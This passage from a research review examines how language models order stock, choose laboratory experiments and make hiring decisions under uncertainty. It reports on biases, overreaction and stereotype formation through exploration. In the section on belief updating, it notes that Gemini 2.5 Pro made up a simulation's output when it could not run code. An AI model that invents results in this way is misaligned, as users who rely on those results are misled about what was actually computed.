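The students ordered too little of the profitable product and too much of the unprofitable one. This pattern is very stable in people. *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) reports it again at two universities and cites earlier work in which it lasted through 100 rounds and appeared among professional purchasing managers. One explanation is that people start from average demand, here about 150, and don't move far enough towards the best order.

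Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have the same bias and sometimes a stronger one, since GPT-4's excess order at the high cost was 70% larger than the students'. But starting from the average demand of 150 doesn't explain why GPT-4 ordered 175 when the best order was 75, because adjusting toward 75 would have put the order below 150. GPT-4's orders seem to have depended very little on the cost. When the cost tripled, GPT-4 cut its order by 7 wodgets, compared with 43 for the students, and Llama raised its order. Across all three kinds of demand, GPT-4's average orders stayed between 163 and 183, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225. Its orders were nearly perfect in two of these conditions only because the best orders there, 165 and 184, were close to what it ordered regardless of condition.

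### What the results could have taught

The models had full feedback. The prompt revealed the demand even when the wodgets sold out, so a seller could work out what any other order would have earned. But the prompt also described the distribution of demand, so an ideal seller would know the best order in the first round and learn nothing useful afterwards. Ignoring the cost is therefore a mistake in solving the problem, and nothing about it requires feedback. (The study had no condition without feedback, which would have settled the matter.)

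Past results could still help a seller who can't do the mathematics. Davis and Flicker list the demands that their participants saw, 15 for each cost. By trying different orders on those demands, a seller would find that 233 would have earned the most at the low cost and 82 at the high cost, close to the true answers of 225 and 75. Fifteen results won't always come this close, but they would usually show that the two products need very different orders. Schweitzer and Cachon's students could look at a table of all their earlier rounds and still didn't find this out.

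The models did not have the same chance, because the published prompts show only the previous round's order, demand and profit, plus the total profit so far. When only one result is available, the best order in hindsight is whatever demand was in that round. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether these models could learn from a full record of past outcomes.

Its measure of learning is the change per round in the distance between the order and the best order. Negative numbers mean improvement.

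| Demand | Model | Cost 3 | Cost 9 | Cost 3, with formula | Cost 9, with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | GPT-4 | +0.41 | +0.77 | +0.48 | +1.19 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.27 | +0.12 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| | Llama | +0.11 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.59 |
| Bell-shaped | GPT-4 | −0.18 | −0.28 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| | Llama | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.16 | −0.11 |
| Skewed | GPT-4 | −1.92 | −0.58 | – | – |
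| | GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.04 | – | – |
| | Llama | +0.21 | +0.11 | – | – |

Without the formula, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both got worse when demand was evenly spread. GPT-4 improved with the other two kinds of demand, and Llama neither improved nor worsened consistently. Most of the changes are smaller than half a wodget a round and are reported without margins of error, so they could easily be noise. The only large change is GPT-4's improvement of 1.92 wodgets a round.

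With the formula, GPT-4o's near-zero figures are a success, because it chose the best order at once and had little left to learn. GPT-4 tended to calculate an answer and then adjust it. In one case, its response gave 225 as the formula's result but chose to order 210, citing the risk of a surplus. If 225 was right, ordering 210 would lose only 4.5 francs, or 0.4% of the profit. But the paper places this response in the high-cost condition, where the formula gives 75, so GPT-4 may also have applied the formula wrongly.

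A third experiment kept the formula but raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that no reasonable order could lose money. When demand was evenly spread, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one wodget of the best. GPT-4 missed by 13 at the low cost, which would lose about 3 francs out of 9,100, while Llama missed by 123. Liu and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that the bias comes from the models' architecture, but the two larger models' remaining errors were too small to matter to a business.

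They also describe a "paradox of intelligence", the more sophisticated GPT-4 doing worse than the more efficient GPT-4o. It isn't clear that this is a paradox, because GPT-4o is the newer model. GPT-4o was also further off than GPT-4 at the low cost without the formula. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found no single trend across several model families. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

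### Chasing the last demand

The other bias in the study, moving an order towards the demand just seen, does depend on feedback. When demand was evenly spread, GPT-4 did this 86% or 93% of the time after the largest quarter of misses, depending on which cost it had faced first. The figures were 100% and 83% for GPT-4o and 69% and 75% for Llama. The students did it 17% and 38% of the time and mostly left their orders unchanged.

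Leaving the order alone is the right response here, because each round's demand was independent of the last. A seller who chases demand adds random variation to the orders, and the cost of this follows from the same split into bias and variance that the first section used for errors in general:

average loss = (bias² + variance of the orders) / 50.

If chasing demand gave the orders a standard deviation of 30 wodgets, it would cost another 18 francs a round, about 2% of the best profit at the low cost and 16% at the high cost. The earlier table leaves out this variation, so the models' true losses must have been larger.

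Liu and colleagues think the bias arises because the way these networks process text gives too much weight to recent information. Their prompts contained no older results, so the experiment can't test this explanation. They also count a shift of one wodget the same as a shift of a hundred.

Earlier orders seem to have affected later ones too. Judging by the study's adjustment scores, GPT-4o ordered about 158 wodgets at the high cost when it started at that cost, but about 179 when it had first ordered at the low cost. This would fit a model that stays close to the last order in its prompt. The study's main argument for such an effect is that GPT-4 chased demand in 77.5% of its early rounds at the low cost and in 80% just after the cost went up. That argument is weaker, because a model that always chases demand would produce the same figures.

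*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models over 20 rounds and came to the opposite conclusion, finding less chasing than in people. Its agents kept a memory of past rounds, and it measured chasing by the correlation between each order and the previous demand, which takes the size of the changes into account. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

The tests confirmed the ordering bias in most models. On a scale where 0 means the best order and 1 means ordering average demand regardless of cost, GPT-4o scored about 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, which would mean ordering about 195 wodgets when the best order is 225. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so its orders were even further from the best order than average demand is. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias. Asking Qwen-2.5 to think more carefully lowered its score from 0.70 to about 0.26.

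Overreaction can do more damage in a supply chain, where a shop's order is its wholesaler's demand. A small swing in sales can then become a large swing at the factory, which is called the bullwhip effect. Zhao and colleagues found it in all five models, and it was worst in Gemini, the one model without an ordering bias. Letting the agents see more about their partners reduced it considerably. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the effect in teams of model agents, but the agents' orders varied much less than people's did in comparable experiments.

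### Newer models and real sales

These experiments leave out much of what makes ordering hard in business. A real seller has to estimate demand, which may change, and a shop that sells out sees only its sales, not the customers it missed. But once a firm has a forecast, ordinary software can calculate how much to order, so a model's bias in that step can lose the firm money only if the firm lets the model make the decision.

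Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 720 simulated cases and 600 cases based on weekly sales of 200 products at the clothing chain H&M in 2019. Unsold stock carried over to the next period at a storage cost. The models had to work out the pattern of demand from past figures, plus dates and product descriptions in the H&M cases. The researchers compared them with a simple program that estimates demand from all past figures and applies a standard ordering rule.

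Costs still had little effect on how much the newer models ordered. When the profit on a sale rose from 1 to 19 times the storage cost, the share of periods in which Gemini had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, while the program's share rose from 47% to 60%. As in the newsvendor problem, this mattered most when margins were thin. With stable demand and a four-period wait for deliveries, Gemini earned 84% of the profit possible with perfect foresight at the higher margin, close to the program's 88%. At the lower margin, it earned less than 2%, compared with the program's 52%.

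The next table gives the same measure of profit averaged over all margins, for cases in which deliveries arrived reliably.

| Demand | Program | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 80% | 65% | 61% | 70% |
| Rising steadily | 63% | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| Falling steadily | 52% | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| H&M sales | 49% | 49% | 43% | 53% |

The models lost to the program when demand was stable, partly because they overreacted to recent demand. In one run, demand averaged about 100 throughout. After demand of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini decided that demand had risen to a higher level, wrote this in the notes it carried forward and forecast 145 to 150. Demand in the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. In another run, a model drew a similar conclusion from demand of 273 and 170 and was right, because average demand had just doubled to 200. Responding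 strongly to recent results is a mistake only if demand is stable, and a real seller rarely knows whether it is.

On the H&M sales data, Gemini matched the program, GPT-5 Mini beat it and Grok did worse. The program is a weak benchmark for seasonal products because it has no information about the season or the type of product. Gemini and Grok beat both the program and their own orders when they only forecast demand and left the order to the software (discussed in a later section). Baek and colleagues treated recorded sales as the true demand and chose products that sold in nearly every week, so their test gives little evidence about products that often sell out.

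## Choosing the next laboratory experiment

A chemist looking for the best conditions for a reaction may have thousands of possible combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration, but money for perhaps fifty experiments. Most combinations will therefore never have a result in the outcome record, and the chooser has to judge them from the few that do.

Language models already choose experiments in working laboratories. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed batches of experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was a cheaper recipe for making protein outside living cells. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the cheapest published recipe. But staff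 also improved the materials during the project, and before the fourth round they gave GPT-5 the paper containing that published recipe. The 40% figure also doesn't compare GPT-5 with another way of choosing experiments, so it's hard to say how much of the saving came from good choices.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) could make that comparison in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* because they used datasets in which earlier researchers had already measured all or most of the combinations. A program looks up the results of each batch a model proposes, and a statistical method can search the same data with the same budget.

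### How a statistical method chooses

The usual statistical approach is Bayesian optimization. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of every untested combination and to estimate how far off each prediction might be. A selection rule then picks the next batch, the laboratory runs it, and the model uses the new results in its next predictions. An untested combination can still get a useful prediction because it shares ingredients with tested ones, whereas in the slot-machine tasks, one machine's results gave no information about the others.

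Suppose the predicted yield is 70%, give or take 5, for one combination and 60%, give or take 15, for another. A greedy rule picks the first. The upper-confidence-bound rule in this study adds twice the uncertainty to each prediction, which gives 80 and 90, so it picks the second. Akke and colleagues also used a much simpler method called directed evolution, which makes no predictions and randomly changes one component of the best combination so far.

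### Seven datasets and three prompts

| Dataset | Combinations | Experiments allowed | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of the enzyme TrpB | 159,129 | 100 | 0.06% |
| Variants of GB1, a protein that binds antibodies | 149,361 | 100 | 0.07% |
| Short peptides that clump together | 8,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Metal mixtures for a catalyst | 2,121 | 50 | 2.4% |
| Direct arylation, a carbon–carbon coupling | 1,728 | 50 | 2.9% |
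| Aryl amination, a carbon–nitrogen coupling | 792 | 50 | 6.3% |
| Molecules for solar cells | 301 | 30 | 10% |

Each campaign had ten rounds. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, all of which now have successors. They ran with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and as agents that could also consult the statistical method. The researchers repeated every condition 15 times.

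Each prompt also had three versions. In direct arylation, for example, one of the choices is the ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and changes how it behaves.

| Version | How a ligand might appear | What the model can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Full names | X-Phos: very bulky, electron-rich | Memory of specific compounds, general chemistry, results |
| Descriptors only | ligand1: very bulky, electron-rich | General chemistry, results |
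| No chemistry | Coupe, from a list of vehicles | Results |

If a model does better with full names than with descriptors, it must be using what it remembers about particular compounds. Any further gain over the last version comes from general chemical knowledge. (The split is less clean for proteins and peptides. Amino acids are easy to recognise from their properties, so they kept their names in the middle version.)

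An eighth dataset, on perovskite materials, showed why the comparison is needed. Given full names, every model consistently put one of the three best candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. A random batch of three from the 192 candidates would do so about 5% of the time. The effect disappeared when the names were removed, so Akke and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised the data and dropped the dataset from the main results. The models didn't appear to have memorised the best candidates in the other seven datasets, though all seven come from published work, some of which may have been in the training text.

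Looking results up also makes the task less noisy than laboratory work. The same combination always returns the same number, whereas in the GPT-5 laboratory, identical reactions on one plate at first varied by more than 40%.

### What the chemistry was worth

The study scores each campaign by the best result found so far, averaged over the rounds, so an early find counts for more than a late one. It then rescales the figure:

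score = (model − random choice) / (best statistical method − random choice).

If the best yield so far averages 60% for random choice, 80% for the best statistical method and 75% for a model, the model scores 0.75. A second version of the score replaces the best yield with the share of the top 2% of combinations found.

It isn't hard to score above 0. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) found the best condition in archived dye-making data at about its seventh measurement, while a random order took 14.5 on average. A score of 1 is a demanding target, because the researchers picked the best statistical method for each dataset after seeing all the results. A chemist starting a new project wouldn't know which method to use.

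In one comparison, the reasoning models' average score was between 0.66 and 0.82 with full names and between 0.63 and 0.77 with no chemical information, so most of their performance came from the experimental results. Akke and colleagues estimate that chemical knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to more than two and a half batches.

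The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, the solar-cell molecules and the peptides. These are the two where the published statistical method did poorly and the researchers substituted one developed for chemical reactions, so the comparison may have been easier there. Averaged over all seven datasets, no model configuration matched the best statistical method, and none clearly beat even the average of the statistical methods. Giving the models access to the statistical tool didn't reliably raise their scores.

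*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. The language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on five of six reaction datasets and spread their choices over a wider range of ingredients. But two of the six datasets cover Suzuki couplings, a famous reaction that Akke and colleagues avoided because the models seemed to know it well. The Bayesian optimizer was also a general-purpose package, while most of the statistical methods in Akke and colleagues' later study had been tuned to the dataset they were tested on.

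Newer models may do better. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, had Claude Opus 5 look for the highest points of well-known mathematical functions, and it beat Bayesian optimization on most of ten tasks. It did worse when the researchers disguised the functions, partly because it had been recognising them. In a search for molecules with given properties, with only 210 evaluations, it did about as well as a specialist program trained on drug-like molecules. Another system, with more software built around a language model, did considerably better.

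### The ligand that two models avoided

Full names sometimes made results worse. The best ligand in the direct arylation data is CgMe-PPh, which has 13 hits on Google Scholar. X-Phos, the best-known strong ligand for this general type of reaction, has 2,600 hits. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose each ligand.

| Version of the prompt | CgMe-PPh | X-Phos |
|---|---|---|
| Full names | 5.6% | 63.3% |
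| Descriptors only | 22.3% | – |
| No chemistry | 48.5% | 12.3% |

There are twelve ligands, so picking at random would select CgMe-PPh 8.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose it less often than that when the prompt gave the ligands' real names. When the ligand was disguised as a vehicle, GPT-5.4's experiments revealed how well it performed, and the model used it in nearly half of them. Qwen3.5 showed a milder form of the same pattern, choosing the ligand 12.7% of the time under its real name and 33.9% when it was disguised. The other three models did not clearly avoid it.

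In a fifth of its campaigns, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh. In the others, it often called the ligand risky because it was unknown, sometimes noted that this might be a reason to explore it, and then left it out. As with the tank top in the clothing task, the name kept the model from collecting the results that would have corrected its judgment.

Results can also weaken such an expectation. When the prompt named the enzyme TrpB, which makes the amino acid tryptophan, the models put more tryptophan into their first batch of variants (6.5% of positions instead of 4.8%), although tryptophan is very rare among the best variants. Over the whole campaign, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Every protein variant must have some amino acid at each position, so evidence against tryptophan accumulates, whereas a model gets no evidence about a ligand it never tries.

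### Testing for overreaction

A model that scores below the statistical methods might be relying on its prior knowledge of chemistry and ignoring the results, or it might be giving too much weight to a few results. Because the scores can't show which, Akke and colleagues looked at how the models' beliefs changed from round to round. They used the principle that a rational person can't expect their next change of belief to go in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have made that change.

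Suppose the evidence so far justifies a 70% belief that a certain ligand is the best. If later experiments settle the question, that belief will rise to 100% in seven such cases out of ten and fall to 0% in the other three, so on average it will still be 70%. A chemist who jumped to 90% on the same evidence will have to come down by 20 points on average, while one who moved only to 55% will have to go up by 15 on average.

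He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement by fitting the line

revision = slope × current belief + constant.

For a rational agent, the slope is zero. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall back, a sign of overreaction. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to climb further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found entrenchment in many models that were forecasting events, discussing contested opinions or judging research papers.

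To apply the test to experiments, Akke and colleagues needed to express the models' beliefs as numbers. They had another model, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its answer) and estimate the probability that the original model assigned to each ingredient or setting being the best of its kind. These estimates contain errors, which make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. For example, if GPT-5-mini estimates a belief of 60% as 70%, its next estimate will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed.

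Their correction predicts each revision from the reading one round earlier:

slope = Cov(*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁),

where *b*ₜ is the reading in round *t* and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. An error in the earlier reading has no connection with errors in the two readings that make up the revision, so it drops out. The researchers tried this on a simulated rational agent with noisy readings. The original formula gave a slope of −0.035, which falsely signals overreaction, and the corrected one gave 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

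Even with the correction, the models overreacted in every round and with all three versions of the prompt. The first results changed their beliefs roughly three times as much as later results did. Their beliefs also changed too much on a related measure, which compares the size of the changes with the reduction in uncertainty. The test covers six of the seven datasets because beliefs about metal mixtures were too hard to determine.

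The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The beliefs that GPT-5-mini extracted were overconfident, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or GPT-5-mini caused this. If GPT-5-mini tends to read mild preferences as near-certainties, it may have created some of the overreaction. The correction wouldn't remove that part, because it assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated. Beliefs inferred from the models' picks gave the same result, but by that measure a sensible explorer who tries an ingredient once and then drops it would also seem to overreact.

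Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they reason without new data and overreact when data keep arriving. Noise can't explain the earlier finding of entrenchment, since it pushes the slope the other way. (In the two-planet game, models barely reacted to disappointing visits, and a later section considers how that stubbornness fits with overreaction.)

The trouble probably isn't the arithmetic of revising a belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify an invented protein as one of eight types, using six possible experiments. The prompt gave all the probabilities needed to interpret a result. Without reasoning, the models gave the right type at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. With reasoning, the best of them matched the ideal. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro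 made up the output when it couldn't run code. When it could, it wrote a proper simulation and again matched the ideal. In a real search, though, no one can tell the model how much one result implies about a thousand untested combinations.

### Intending to explore

The reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces, and they seem to have acted on this. Of the ideas they proposed exploring, 94% included at least one ingredient or setting that appeared in the next batch.

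The reasoning models' batches nevertheless stayed close to combinations already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues measured the share of components in each proposal that differed from the nearest tested combination. For example, changing only the temperature of a tested five-component reaction scores one fifth. The reasoning models' proposals scored about 30 percentage points lower than random untested combinations, a difference of about one and a half components out of five. The greedy statistical rule scored about 25 points lower than random, and the upper-confidence-bound rule about 15. Only directed evolution, which changes one component by design, stayed closer to tested combinations.

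Turning reasoning on moved the proposals even closer to the record. When the reasoning traces contained stronger statements of intent to explore, the proposals used untried ingredients and settings only slightly more, and the combinations were no more distant or unusual.

One batch from Qwen3.5, working on direct arylation with the statistical tool, shows how this can happen. The tool recommended an untested ligand with a particular solvent. Qwen rejected this combination because it had already picked the ligand twice with other solvents. It filled the last two places with variations on X-Phos and described the batch as balanced. All five reactions used the same concentration, and four used the same base. Changing one thing at a time is respectable laboratory practice because it makes results easy to interpret, but it leaves most of the 1,728 combinations untested.

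This clustering may bear on an older, more drastic finding. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had models pick 128 genes a round for five rounds to find those that affect a given trait of a cell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 such genes per run across five datasets. When the researchers shuffled the results, giving each gene another gene's outcome, the model found 54. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models ignored feedback. Akke and colleagues point out that shuffling leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a model that picks genes similar to those listed might search in much the same way.

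But that explanation is incomplete, because a model that overreacts to results should make much worse choices when the results are false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have relied on what it knew about genes instead. No one has yet repeated the shuffling test with the newer models and the seven datasets.

### Removing the record

A sentence asking the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty barely changed how far they explored. An instruction to explore had helped a lot in the clothing task, where the model only had to try three items. Here it would have to work out which of thousands of combinations are the most uncertain. The statistical tool supplies that information, and using it moved the models about halfway from their usual avoidance of uncertain combinations to the behaviour of statistical rules that favour them.

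Akke and colleagues then deleted the list of past results from the agents' prompts. The tool still learned from every result, so the agents could use the data only through its predictions. They now chose uncertain combinations about as readily as Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, and a stated intention to explore now went with more exploration. The researchers had also switched off the tool's filters, which let an agent exclude ingredients, but a follow-up with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed that deleting the list accounted for most of the change.

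This is good evidence that the list itself limits the models' exploration. How much exploration recovers without it depends on the measure. In the follow-up, which used the two models that clustered most, the distance from past results grew by only about 5 percentage points, so their choices were still about as close to past results as the greedy rule's. Some of the added exploration must also come from the tool, since an agent without a record has little else to guide its choices.

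More exploration didn't bring better results. In the same follow-up, deleting the list changed the average score by between −0.06 and +0.02 with full names and between −0.02 and +0.05 with no chemistry, so there may have been no change. Staying close to past successes can be a good strategy when similar combinations give similar results and the budget is small. Deleting the list seemed to help more on datasets where the upper-confidence-bound rule beat directed evolution, but with only seven datasets, this could easily be chance.

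## Hiring on the record of earlier hires

When an employer overlooks good applicants, the applicants lose out as well as the employer, whereas a laboratory that overlooks a good reaction just misses a better yield. The employer's results don't include the applicants' loss. Hiring also gives only partial feedback, since an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done.

### How one failed hire becomes a group difference

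Suppose an employer has 40 vacancies and each one attracts two applicants, one from Easton and one from Weston. Every applicant has an 80% chance of doing well, but the employer doesn't know this, and the applications look alike except for the town. The first hire, from Easton, does well. The second, from Weston, fails. After that, the employer always hires from the town with the better record. A typical run would look like this:

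| After | Easton hires who did well | Weston hires who did well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hires | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 10 hires | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 40 hires | 31 of 39 (79%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The record now shows a gap of 79 points between two equally good groups. A more cautious employer might start each town's record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That would put Weston at 33% instead of 0%, but Easton would be ahead at 67%. The employer would still stop hiring from Weston, and the false gap would remain.

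The employer's regret is zero, because everyone it could have hired had the same chance of doing well. But Weston's applicants got one job, when an even split would have given them 20. If they had been better, with a 90% chance of doing well, the employer would also have lost about four good hires over the remaining 38 vacancies.

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) studied how people can form false stereotypes in this way, even when each choice makes sense at the time. Researchers have tested language models with a later version of the study's hiring game.

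### Four villages and twenty jobs

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring consultant in the imaginary Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw one vacancy and chose among four applicants, one each from the villages of Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It earned a point if the hire was a good fit, and it saw the result of each hire before the next round. The 20 jobs fell into four classes, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

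To measure how strongly a model sorted the villages into different kinds of work, the researchers used a stratification index:

index = 2 − average of *H* over the four villages, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Here *p* is the share of a village's hires that went into each class of job. The index is 0 if each village's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if they are all in one. The table shows some of the results, from 30 games for each combination of model and prompt type.

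| Chooser | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B), reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each village gets only about ten hires, and so few hires rarely spread evenly by chance. Most of the models sorted the villages much more strongly than people did. All of these models now have successors.

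As in the two-town example, the sorting didn't lower the expected payoff. Because the success rate was 90%, the sorting probably came more from early successes than from early failures. If a Tufa doctor works out, a model maximizing points has little reason to try a Reku doctor next.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the villages' names caused the sorting. The jobs that went to each village differed from game to game about as much as in the human experiment, which suggests that most of the sorting came from the results. But one of their checks is weaker than they suggest. They asked the models to fill single vacancies with no record, pooled 400 such choices for each model and prompt, and found indexes below 0.25, the score for random assignment. That benchmark comes from games with only 40 hires. Over 400 hires, chance differences mostly average out, and random assignment would score about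 0.02 if the villages got similar numbers of jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when answering directly, and its sorting also varied least from game to game, so it may have started with some preference about which village suits which job.

Newer and larger models sorted more strongly than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, whose index was about what random assignment would produce. A model that learns nothing from the results would score the same as Haiku, so Haiku's low index doesn't necessarily mean it is fairer.

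### Paying the model for variety

Having the models reason before answering reduced the sorting only slightly, and making their word choice more random made a significant difference in only one of four models. Lowering everyone's chance of success to 10% helped more. Llama 4 Maverick then scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. With more realistic success rates (6% to 87%, depending on the job), GPT-4o still scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

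More information about the applicants also helped, especially when it seemed relevant. In a similar task about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo, which have no obvious bearing on how well someone would settle in, lowered it by 0.42.

Asking the models to be fair had mixed results. The most effective change was to offer a bonus for variety on top of the point for a good hire:

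bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that village in that class of job).

Nearly all the models then sorted the villages less than random assignment would, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. The bonus helps explain this result, because it makes variety the highest-scoring strategy. Giving ten jobs in one class to the same village yields 2.9 bonus points in total, while rotating them among the four villages yields 6.7.

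The bonus can also outweigh real differences between villages. After one hire from a village, the next hire from it earns a bonus of 0.5, while a hire from an untried village earns 1. So a model that maximises its total should switch to the untried village even if its applicants are up to 50 percentage points less likely to succeed. When Wu and colleagues gave each village a class of job that really suited it, the bonus lowered the success rate. An employer who doesn't know whether such differences exist can't tell in advance whether the bonus will help.

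### Exploring with real applications

Another approach is to give extra credit for uncertainty, as the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) does. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They used statistical programs and no language model.

The company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of its interviews didn't lead to a hire. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of two programs. Both programs learned from applications from 2016 and 2017, then updated as new results came in until April 2019. The greedy program picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The exploring program used UCB, which gave a larger bonus to applicants whose education,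 work history or other details were unusual in the data.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy program | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters, the greedy program cut these applicants' share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring program more than doubled it. Both programs would have produced far more hires per interview than the recruiters did.

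By these estimates, the exploring program led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the greedy one. That difference is uncertain because nobody knows how most of the applicants the programs picked would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues estimated this from similar applicants whom the company did interview. Among those interviewees, whose outcomes are known, the ones only the exploring program favoured did at least as well as the ones only the greedy program favoured.

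The estimates would be wrong if recruiters had spotted strengths or weaknesses that the data don't record. The company assigned applications to screeners at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict screeners with lenient ones. If screeners were good at spotting such things, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees, but they didn't.

Two other limits are harder to overcome. First, the programs could learn only from interviews that took place. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that picks 50 theatre majors when the company interviewed only five. With five results instead of 50, the program stays uncertain about theatre majors for longer and keeps picking them. The 24.3% might therefore have been lower in live use. Second, the study mainly measures an applicant's quality by whether the company would hire them. If the interviewers were prejudiced,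 their prejudice would look like a difference in quality. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small number of hires, and these tentatively supported the programs' choices.

The exploring program chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had, without a target for any group. It still did so when its data left out race, ethnicity and gender.

### The same mistake at every employer

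Suppose ten employers each start by hiring one person from Easton and one from Weston. The chance that the Easton hire does well and the Weston hire fails is .8 × .2, or 16%. If each employer keeps its own record, the chance that all ten stop hiring from Weston for this reason is .16¹⁰, about one in 90 million. If all ten rely on one shared record of two hires, the chance is 16%. Any single employer is equally likely to exclude Weston applicants in both cases, but with separate records at least one of the ten will almost certainly still consider them.

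In the Toma City game, models mostly developed different biases in different runs. Employers that use the same model but keep separate records might therefore make different mistakes. That protection against shared mistakes disappears if the employers share a record, or if the models start with the same bias.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) looked for shared biases in open models from ten providers, including Google, Nvidia and Alibaba. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to invite for an interview. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a program that predicts text into an assistant.

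A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

Much of this agreement may be justified, since every model should reject the weaker of two candidates. After post-training, the candidates' qualifications explained more of the models' choices, and most of the extra agreement was unrelated to race, gender or age. But the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and post-training had shifted eight of the ten models against older candidates.

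If one firm undervalues older people, its competitors can hire them and find out how good they are, but when every firm does so, fewer get the results that would correct the mistake. Human reviewers may not correct it either. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Bone and colleagues tested one-off choices without any record of earlier hires, so their study can't show whether learning from results would weaken or entrench the age bias.

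Real hiring data show a similar concentration of rejections, though from an older kind of system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. The vendor's programs rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of these people would have been rejected for all four. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

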